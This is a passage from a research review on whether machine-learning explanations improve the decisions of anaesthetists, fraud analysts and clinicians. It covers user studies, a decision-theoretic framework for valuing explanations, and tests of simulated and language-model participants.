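In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017; journal version 2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues present Prescience, a system built to warn doctors that a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall. Sensors in operating rooms already measure blood oxygen continuously, but they show a fall only once it has begun. Prescience estimates the risk that the level will drop to 92% or lower, either at some point in the operation or within the next five minutes. The team developed and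 tested it on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

The system shows the patient's odds of low oxygen as a multiple of the usual odds, along with the features that raised or lowered them. In the paper's example, the odds are 2.4 times the usual, which is the product of 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient breathes out per breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index, and 1.2 for everything else. Lundberg and colleagues expected the reasons to be useful as well as the number, because an anaesthetist can't change a patient's weight during surgery but may be able to correct the breathing.

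Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations on a web page and estimated each patient's risk of low oxygen. There were 198 estimates to make at the start of an operation and 523 during one. The researchers split the cases in half, and each doctor had Prescience's help with only one half, so nobody judged the same case with and without it. They scored the estimates by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random case that ended in low oxygen received a higher estimate than a random case that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

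| Who estimated the risk | AUC, whole operation | AUC, next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience's estimate and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The study had no group of doctors who saw Prescience's estimate without the explanation, so its data don't show whether the explanation helped or hurt. For the whole operation, doctors who saw both scored 0.76, while a doctor who typed in Prescience's estimate every time would have scored 0.83. The explanation would have raised scores by 0.06 if doctors who saw only the estimate had scored 0.70, and lowered them by 0.04 if they had scored 0.80.

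Lundberg and colleagues also noticed that when the doctors moved their estimate away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The doctors could see the explanation when they made these bad corrections. It may still have prevented others, but testing that would have required a group that saw Prescience's estimates without explanations, which the study lacked.

Lundberg and colleagues calculated the p-values for the improvement, which are below 0.0001, by resampling the cases but not the doctors. The p-values are therefore good evidence that these five anaesthetists would do better with Prescience on other cases, but much weaker evidence that other anaesthetists would. The paper's most quoted estimate extrapolates to the whole United States, where doctors would anticipate 30% of low-oxygen events with Prescience instead of 15%, or 2.4 million more a year. The 15% is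 an assumption, and a doctor who anticipates an event may be unable to prevent it. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that only 20% of the predicted risk depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls.

### Three fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested explanations on a system that an online retailer was already using. They included a group that saw the output without an explanation. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score. The system approves purchases with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the uncertain cases in between to human analysts, who see details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the card's history.

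Three professional analysts first made decisions on 200 transactions using the purchase data alone, then on 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they made decisions on 300 transactions with each of three kinds of explanation: LIME, SHAP, and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Every explanation showed six features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away. The researchers had picked the transactions so that half were frauds.

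The analysts were right on 62.0% of transactions with the data alone and 51.0% with the score added. With explanations they were right on 56.5% to 59.7%, depending on the explanation method. They averaged 59.5 seconds per transaction with the data alone, 44.6 seconds with the score added, and between 43.0 and 50.3 seconds with explanations.

The apparent recovery in accuracy when explanations were added to the score was not statistically significant, according to the results section. The abstract could mislead readers on this point, because it states that all three methods improve accuracy over the score alone. The significant change was the fall in accuracy when the score was shown (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10). Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the earlier team had attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, which the earlier paper does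 not report. Jesus and three others co-wrote both papers.

The gain was not significant, but it may not have been zero. If the decisions are independent, the 95% interval for the average gain from the three methods over the score alone runs from about zero to 15 percentage points. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 points, far more than most explanations are likely to produce.

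The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. Analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly, and they took longest with it. Yet accuracy differed by only about three points among the three methods. Showing analysts mostly different reasons had no effect on accuracy that a study of this size could detect.

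### The cost of a wrong decision

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen. To match the analysts' normal work more closely, they set the share of frauds at 15%, the real rate among purchases that reach the analysts, and let the analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The earlier study had allowed them only to approve or decline. Each condition had 500 transactions.

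They also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because a retailer loses different amounts from different mistakes. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

percent dollar regret = (losses from legitimate sales declined + losses from frauds approved) ÷ (revenue from approving every legitimate sale)

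The calculation for a $100 purchase uses four parameters:

- λ = 3 is the value of the customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the present one. Approving a legitimate $100 sale is therefore worth $400.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a customer whose card is declined does not complete the purchase some other way.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that this customer never returns.
- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the purchase. It covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge and the risk of attracting more fraud.

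If an analyst declines a legitimate $100 sale, the retailer loses β + δλ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, or $80. If an analyst approves a $100 fraud, the retailer loses three times its value, or $300. Declining a fraud costs nothing.

The paper prints α as −3, which makes sense as a revenue because a missed fraud loses $300. But the numerator adds up losses, so α must be +3 there. With −3, every fraud that an analyst approved would reduce the regret.

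Suppose two analysts each review 20 purchases of $100, of which 17 are legitimate and three are frauds. Perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400 = $6,800. One analyst stops all three frauds but also declines three legitimate sales, and the other approves everything. Both are right on 85% of the purchases, but the first analyst's mistakes cost $240, a regret of 3.5%, while the second's cost $900, a regret of 13.2%.

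The parameters are partly guesses. Amarasinghe and colleagues based λ on how often customers had returned within a year, and α and δ on what the analysts told them. They had no data on how often declined customers pay another way, so they set β at 50%. They then recalculated the results with other values, including costs of a missed fraud from one to six times the purchase amount. No combination of values produced a significant difference between conditions.

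### Explanations against placebos

There were seven conditions: the data alone, the score, the three explanation methods and two placebo explanations. One placebo showed random features and the other showed irrelevant details, both in the same red and green format as the real explanations.

| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
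| Purchase data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

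The score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce regret. Adding real explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per decision with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) than with the score alone.

Real explanations did raise confidence. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and between 27% and 36% of the time with a real explanation. With the placebos, confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and analysts rated the quality of the information lower than when they had only the purchase data, although they still had that data and the score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one. But their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real explanations, so a questionnaire would have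 shown a difference that had no effect on the retailer's losses.

The accuracy column is a poor measure of performance here. A rule that approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If frauds and legitimate purchases had the same average value, its regret would be about 13%, higher than the analysts' regret in any condition.

If decisions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the combined effect of the three real explanation methods on accuracy runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 4, which excludes a gain as large as the earlier figures suggested. The evidence is thinner for catching fraud, the more expensive problem, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and about 39% with a real explanation. The interval for this change runs from a loss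 of 23 points to a gain of 3, so explanations may have made the analysts miss more fraud.

The reported times include a ten-minute penalty for every purchase that an analyst referred to a senior colleague. Analysts referred 5.9% of purchases with the data alone and 2.2% with the score, and this difference in penalties accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The penalty also affects the comparison with the placebos. Decisions took 11 seconds longer with SHAP than with random features, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos. But analysts referred 3.2% of purchases with SHAP and 1.2% with random features, and the 12-second difference in penalties covers the whole gap. Without the penalties, both conditions took a little under 50 seconds per decision, against 38 seconds with the score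 alone, so the analysts seem to have spent as long on random features as on real ones.

### Why the two fraud studies differ

With the score, accuracy fell by 11 points in one study and rose by almost 6 in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to design choices, especially the share of frauds. The published figures can be used to check how much of the difference this explains. If only 15% of purchases in the earlier study had been frauds, and its analysts had still caught the same proportion of frauds and approved the same proportion of legitimate purchases, their accuracy would have been as follows.

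| What analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues, 50% frauds | The same, recalculated for 15% frauds | Amarasinghe and colleagues, 15% frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |

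Most of the difference between the studies disappears. The earlier paper's main finding, that analysts decide most accurately with the data alone, also disappears, because it depended on having equal numbers of frauds and legitimate purchases. Analysts who expect about one purchase in seven to be fraudulent will approve too many when half of them are.

The two studies' results for the score condition still differ by 10 points. In the earlier study, this condition contained 200 transactions, of which about 100 were legitimate, so the recalculated 72.1% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. Chance could account for much of the gap but probably not for all of it. The apparent benefit of explanations in the earlier study comes from comparing them with this one unusually poor condition.

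In both studies, the analysts worked through the conditions in the same order: data first, then the score, then explanations. In the later study, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last. The effect of the extra information therefore can't be separated from improvement with practice or decline from boredom, and larger samples would not fix this. With only three analysts, the researchers could not randomly assign people to conditions, but they could have given each analyst a different order.

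The study also had only three participants, although they were all of the partner organisation's analysts for this kind of fraud. The results describe how these three used feature attributions on purchases that were hard for the model to classify. Explanations may be uninformative in such cases, because every score the analysts saw was between 500 and 617 on a scale of 1,000 or came from one of the retailer's special rules.

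Interviews after the later study suggest how the effect might vary with more people. One analyst became faster by no longer using explanations that did not make sense. Another checked each explanation against the data, but expected to speed up after gaining some trust in them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. They also pointed out that they get regular feedback on their mistakes in their normal job, which neither experiment provided.

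### Clinicians with and without the explanation

One randomised study in medicine has both a comparison group and a larger sample. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) sent an online survey to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

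Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately made biased. Patient Safety Learning (2023) summarizes the study's results. Clinicians who saw the standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than they were without AI, a figure that combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the loss.

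The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that used low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. The explanations highlighted this, but clinicians still followed the model.

The students in the LIME paper had done much better with a similar clue, and nearly all of them noticed that the wolf classifier might be relying on snow. But the researchers had asked them how they thought the classifier worked, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients. People looking for a fault in a model may find it in an explanation that doesn't help a busy user. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, and clinicians may also be less careful with written cases in a survey than with real patients.

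*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counts an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons among the better ones in its field. The surgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the heat map produced no significant further gain. If every surgeon read all 25 scans in each condition, the gain with the heat map was seven correct readings out of 875.

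The conditions came in sequence, so practice may have contributed to either gain. The study was also far too small to distinguish a 0.8-point gain from zero. Researchers would need about 26,000 independent readings per condition, or more than 1,000 surgeons reading 25 scans each, to reliably detect a gain that small between separate groups of surgeons. Having the same surgeons read in every condition reduces that number, but it would still be very large. Even if the effect is real, a hospital could reasonably decide that it is too small to justify the screen space.

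The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. Several of these measured something other than decisions. The one it calls the most rigorous compared three kinds of explanation by measuring understanding, trust and satisfaction in 118 non-experts. Another asked 97 clinicians what they thought of Grad-CAM heat maps. Their opinions were favourable, as the fraud analysts' had been, though the analysts' decisions did not improve.

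The choice of cases can also produce favourable results on decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports in its title that explained advice made diagnoses more accurate. But its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct, so the study could not show whether the explanations would also have led them to accept wrong advice. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends that later studies include wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues' study did include wrong advice, which lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than twice as much as good advice with explanations had raised it.

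### Outcomes for patients

All these experiments score what professionals estimate or choose in recorded or written cases. Percent dollar regret measures choices in money, but the retailer did not gain or lose anything from the experiment. A field trial would put the system into use and measure what happens to patients or customers.

The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a trial of a warning system for low blood pressure during surgery. The system calculates 23 measurements from the continuous trace of the patient's arterial pressure and warns the team before the pressure falls. The researchers randomly assigned patients to care with the system or to standard care. Patients whose team had the warnings spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes for those given standard care (p < 0.001).

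This is much stronger evidence of a benefit than a score on replayed operations, because the anaesthetists had to notice the warning, believe it and treat the patient in time. But low blood pressure is a proxy for the complications that doctors want to prevent. The trial also compared the whole system with standard care, so it does not show whether adding reasons to a warning helps.

In 2017, Lundberg and colleagues called for trials of Prescience during live operations. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed the field in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* and listed the lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, among the critical gaps. They also found that most of these prediction models are still not used at the bedside, although they regularly outperform doctors' existing scoring tools. SHAP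 had become the most common way to explain the models, so researchers in this specialty had widely adopted it without showing that it changes patient outcomes.

### How rare tests with people are

Estimates of the share of explainable AI papers that test explanations with people range from about one in five to fewer than one in a hundred. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about a fifth evaluated their method with users, while a third relied on examples alone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), who cite Nauta's review, aimed to cover the whole literature and reported the lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

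Working with a librarian, Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, in four steps:

1. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI by looking for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation "XAI".
2. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".
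3. They read these and removed 16 that were off topic, which left 237.
4. They found that 128 of the 237 had tested the explanations with people. That is 54% of the papers they read and 0.7% of the 18,254.

The 0.7% figure is calculated as if none of the 18,001 papers outside the 253 ran a study with people. Some of them must have, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases does not include "user study" or "participants". The search would have missed the anaesthetist study and both fraud studies, which all tested explanations with working professionals, because their abstracts contain none of the required pairs of words.

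The 0.7% figure is therefore a lower limit. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. To reach the one-fifth share that Nauta and colleagues reported, the search would have had to miss about 3,500 papers with human tests. Reading a random sample of 300 of the papers the search excluded would show whether it missed that many, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less.

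The two reviews also cover different kinds of paper, and the share that include user testing evidently depends on which papers a review counts. Leading AI conferences publish many papers that propose a new explanation method, and their reviewers may ask for evidence that it works. Scopus includes papers from every field, and many probably just apply an existing tool such as SHAP to a model of crop yields or machine failures. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific papers need no test with users, because experts can check the claimed discovery directly, but they think such papers are a small minority. A smaller survey that they cite found user testing in eight of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error.

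Neither figure measures how often researchers have tested explanations as the fraud studies did, with professionals, real cases and a separate group that saw only the output. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many recruited college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Many only asked people whether the method seemed explainable, or whether they preferred the new explanation to a plainly worse one.

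## Estimating an explanation's value with decision theory and simulated users

When an experiment finds that an explanation had no effect, as the later fraud study did, the researchers still do not know why. The explanation may have contained nothing useful, people may have ignored it, or they may already have been deciding about as well as anyone could with the facts on the screen. A designer would replace the explanation in the first case, train the users in the second and choose another task in the third. Accuracy figures alone do not distinguish these cases, because they leave out the best score anyone could have reached.

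Guo and colleagues propose a way to calculate that score using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They count an explanation as valuable only if it raises the decision-maker's expected score.

### The best possible score

In their framework, a decision problem has four parts:

- a set of actions that the person can choose from;
- a set of states, which are the possible truths about the case;
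- a utility function u(a, s), which gives the score for taking action a when the truth is s;
- a prior, which is the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case.

The main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not ordering it scores ε, a number between 0 and 1, in either case. A high ε means that sparing patients the procedure is important.

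Suppose ε is 0.5 and half of all patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing about individual patients averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if she orders a biopsy for everyone, and also 0.5 if she orders none. A doctor who always knew the truth would order biopsies only for the sick, scoring 1 for them and 0.5 for everyone else, which averages 0.75. No radiograph, model or explanation can therefore raise the uninformed doctor's average by more than 0.25.

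In symbols, the best score without information is

R(nothing) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

where E is the average over the states, weighted by the prior. If the doctor first sees some signal V, such as a radiograph, the best score is

R(V) = E over v of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] }

For each value v of the signal, an ideal reasoner computes the probability of each state given v and picks the action with the highest expected score. R(V) is the average of these scores over all the values. The signal's value of information is R(V) − R(nothing). Nobody who sees the same signal can do better on average, because the ideal reasoner knows exactly how often each signal value occurs with each state.

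### Three quantities to estimate

Guo and colleagues use these scores to define three quantities. X is all the facts about the case that the person can see, and H is the decisions people make without the explanation.

- Theoretic value = R(X) − R(nothing). This is the most that anyone could gain by using the facts perfectly.
- Human-complementary value = R(X) − R(H). This is the part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
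- Behavioural value = B(with) − B(without), where B is the average score that real people achieve with or without the explanation.

R(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the person's decision and knows how often such decisions are right. The behavioural value is the explanation's incremental effect, and measuring it requires a randomised experiment. Researchers can estimate the other two quantities before anyone sees an explanation.

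The following figures for the biopsy example are invented. Suppose the radiograph suggests disease in half of the patients and is right for 80% of patients in each half. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the half with suggested disease. It scores 0.80 on average for those patients and 0.50 for the rest, so R(X) is 0.65 and the theoretic value is 0.15. Doctors without an explanation also order biopsies for half of the patients, but only 70% of those patients have the disease, so R(H) is (0.70 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.60 and the human-complementary value is 0.05. If an explanation raises the 70% to 74%, the doctors' score rises to 0.62 and the behavioural value is 0.02.

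A gain of 0.02 is 40% of what the doctors were still missing, though it is small next to the 0.15 that the radiograph is worth. These values also help interpret a null result. If the theoretic value is close to zero, the task was poorly suited to detecting a benefit. If only the human-complementary value is close to zero, people already knew what they could learn from the facts. If both are large and the behavioural value is zero, people could have done better, but the explanation did not help them do so.

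*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the AI's output. A better benchmark score suggests the output is more informative on its own, but an assistant's usefulness depends on the value of its output combined with what the person already knows.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given task. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it makes researchers choose a task with something to gain before they choose an explanation. To compare explanations, they split the theoretic value in two. The independent part, R(Z) − R(nothing), is what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation Z alone. The contextual part, R(X) − R(Z), is what the reasoner could still gain from the facts of the case, X.

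### What an ideal reasoner learns from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the facts and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from them:

R(facts, output, explanation) = R(facts, output)

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If a fixed procedure can turn one signal into another, the second signal cannot support better decisions than the first. SHAP is such a procedure, since it computes a list of contributions from an applicant's details and the model's output. An ideal reasoner with the same details already knows how likely an applicant like this is to default, and the list cannot change that probability.

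The same argument applies to the model's output. The model computes it from the facts, so an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees gains nothing from it. People do gain from it, as Lai and Tan's workers did even though they could read every word the model used. The proposition therefore describes ideal reasoners rather than predicting what people will do. It implies that when people already see all the model's inputs, an explanation can help only by making up for shortcomings in how they use those inputs.

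Guo and colleagues describe several such shortfalls. Some people perceive the facts imperfectly, like a doctor who cannot read a radiograph well. An explanation can help them if its relationship to the truth is easier to learn than the radiograph's. Others judge the probabilities correctly but choose carelessly, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation may help them estimate the chance that the model is right and so decide how much weight to give its output. People who know nothing about the subject or the model have no basis for judging either, so they need to be told directly how likely the output is to be correct. The hotel review task fits this last case, since workers did at least as well with a sentence about the model's accuracy as with a heat map.

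This suggests that designers should start with people who have no explanation, find out which information they fail to use, and choose an explanation that supplies it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a related framework and a version of SHAP based on the information that a signal adds to a decision. It leaves testing that version in real use to future work.

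The proposition holds only under certain conditions. If the model uses inputs that the person cannot see, an explanation that names them can give even an ideal reasoner new information. An explanation can also inform an ideal reasoner who is auditing the model rather than deciding a case. For example, an accurate explanation might show whether a lending model relies on neighbourhoods, which an auditor could not establish from one applicant's details and refusal.

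The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues illustrate how the split into independent and contextual value can also mislead. If the true exit is equally likely to be any of the four, guessing scores 0.25, while an ideal reasoner who sees the maze scores 1 with or without the AI's help. The AI was right for 80% of the mazes, so its suggested exit alone is worth 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Someone who saw the highlighted route without the maze could not tell whether it crossed a wall, so the route alone is also worth about 0.55. Yet only the route helped people in the hard mazes, because they could check it against the maze. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations with higher independent value may not work better in practice.

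They also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer. They argue that an explanation can help people make better use of what they know without revealing the truth. A warning that the model is unreliable doesn't help an expert verify an answer, but it could lead her to trust her own judgement. Their argument is a fair correction if "help" means a higher average score. It conflicts less with the narrower claim that people need something to check before they can reject a particular wrong answer.

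### Estimates from real data

Guo and colleagues applied the biopsy example to hospital records and chest radiographs, with ε set to 0.5. The disease was heart dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score without information, so an explanation had room to help. They then generated LIME and SHAP explanations and two kinds of example: the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar with a different one. The examples had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth far less alone than the radiographs and records.

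The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the simulated doctors' decisions contained almost no information. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, and real doctors' decisions might have left much less room for improvement.

They also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, leaving a lot to gain. The heat maps and similar reviews alone captured 40% to 50% of it. All the explanations improved decisions, and even the random heat maps raised accuracy by 7 points. On Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, people's own decisions had already captured almost everything the explanations offered, with one exception among the book reviews. The explanations' behavioural values ranged from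 −2 to +1 points.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the framework would have predicted the disappointing result on the beer and book reviews. That is plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the analysis, and the comparison rests on two experiments. The random heat maps highlight words without regard to the model or the review, so their 7-point gain cannot have come from information. It probably came from people accepting more of the model's labels, as the original experiment suggested, but the framework's behavioural value does not distinguish this from a gain in understanding.

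The best possible score is hard to estimate for texts and images. Every review is unique, so a program that looked up the outcome for each one would appear to predict perfectly. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases into clusters and limit how far the score on one half of the data may exceed the score on the other half. The estimate depends on how good the clusters are. For the hotel reviews, their rounded figures imply a theoretic value near 0.5, the highest possible on a yes-or-no task. An ideal reasoner would then be right almost every time, although Lai and Tan's model was right only 87% of the time. The estimated best score may be too high, in which case people had less to gain than the analysis suggests.

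### Programs trained in place of users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, offer a cheaper way to screen explanations before a user study. Their method, SimEvals, replaces each group of participants with a machine-learning program:

1. The researcher builds a set of questions with known answers, along with exactly the information that participants would see.
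2. A program learns to answer the questions from some of these examples. The researcher trains a separate program for each kind of explanation and one for no explanation.
3. Each program answers new questions, and its accuracy shows how much its information helps.

Chen and colleagues compared the programs with people on three tasks. For forward prediction, they used human results from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition. In the counterfactual task, workers said whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. In the faulty-data task, they said whether the model's training data contained an error. To create the error, the researchers replaced some high earners' ages with the average age, 38. Besides LIME, SHAP and Anchor, the study used generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature and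 can display those curves as their own explanation.

| Task | Information | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
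| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The explanations that helped the programs most also helped people most. Both did by far the best with LIME on the counterfactual task, and both did much worse with LIME than with SHAP or GAM on the faulty data. Smaller differences did not carry over. On the counterfactual task, the programs did better with SHAP than with GAM, and better with GAM than with no explanation. People had the opposite order, though their differences were not significant. Chen and colleagues warn researchers to rely only on large gaps and not to treat a program's accuracy as an estimate of people's accuracy.

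Dropping an explanation is sensible if a trained program learns nothing from it. A program's success is weaker evidence that the explanation will help people, because a person may not read every number as a program does. The programs also answered questions about models rather than deciding cases with a model's help, so these results do not show that the method can forecast decision outcomes.

The ideal-reasoner proposition suggests that the method would be hard to extend to decisions. Suppose a program learns to detect fake hotel reviews from the text, the model's label and a heat map. With more examples and computing power, it approaches an ideal reasoner, for whom the heat map adds nothing. A strong enough program would therefore not benefit from the heat map even where people do, so a simulated user needs human weaknesses to predict human results.

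### Language models as participants

Language models learn from human writing, so they might have some of those weaknesses. Researchers in psychology and economics began using them as participants around 2023, and work on explanations followed. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study with seven language models in place of people. The study compared causal explanations, which give the reason for an output, with counterfactual ones. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted an app's output and rated their confidence. The app judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit in one version and whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe in the other.

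The original study tested the effects of familiarity, kind of explanation, and their interaction on each of three measures, giving nine statistical results. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched six of the nine. They matched every result for predictions but did badly on confidence. Six is not much, because if each result could go only two ways, coin tosses would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and six was the best score among seven models. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge.

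The largest test so far is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, and asked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people. Their reasoning resembles using two badly set thermometers to tell which of two rooms is warmer. Both can be wrong about the temperature and still get the order right, as long as their errors differ by less than the rooms do. In the same way, a language model will rank two explanations correctly if

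|error for explanation 1 − error for explanation 2| < |people's score with 1 − people's score with 2|

where each error is the gap between the model's average score and people's.

The average rank correlation with people was 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, and every model had a positive average. The studies differ greatly in how close they come to decisions:

| Human study | What it measured | Average correlation over 14 models |
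|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Stated intention to see a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Accuracy on new cases after studying explanations | 0.71 |
| Reliance on AI advice | Accuracy of decisions | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | The model's accuracy after people edited its data | 0.57 |
| Advice to refused loan applicants | Stated willingness to follow the advice | 0.51 |

The reliance study is the closest to this report's question, but it is weaker evidence than its correlation of 0.67 suggests. It ranks only three conditions, and a random order of three has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5. The models also probably share many errors because they learned from similar text, so their 14 positive results are far from independent. The control condition included no AI advice, so the comparison mixes the effects of the advice and the explanation.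 A second reliance task, classifying short biographies, did not work as a test because the language models did very well without help, and Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results.

Their inequality implies that language models can be trusted to rank explanations when people's results differ a lot, but a small human study could detect such differences anyway. In decision experiments, adding an explanation often changes accuracy by a point or two. To rank the two conditions correctly, a language model would then have to make almost the same error in both.

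Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses per condition were enough to recover about 93% of a language model's own rankings from its full data. More responses make the model's ranking more stable but no closer to the human one. Newer models did not clearly do better. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.88, while GPT-5.5 had 0.71.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared how often people and language models rely on an AI's answers. In the human experiment they used, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose between relying on it and looking up the answer themselves. The answers covered five subjects and came in confident, moderate or hesitant wording. For confident answers about college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90.1% of the time, while three small language models given the same choice did so 5.2%,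 9.9% and 94.8% of the time.

Larger models came closer, but the most accurate was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It was also off by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects, more than the 4.6-point error from assuming no differences. Another model ranked the 15 conditions almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points. Wang and Hu conclude that these models cannot replace human measurements of reliance. They tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. They also had to guess some details of the original experiment.

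### Using simulated participants without trusting them

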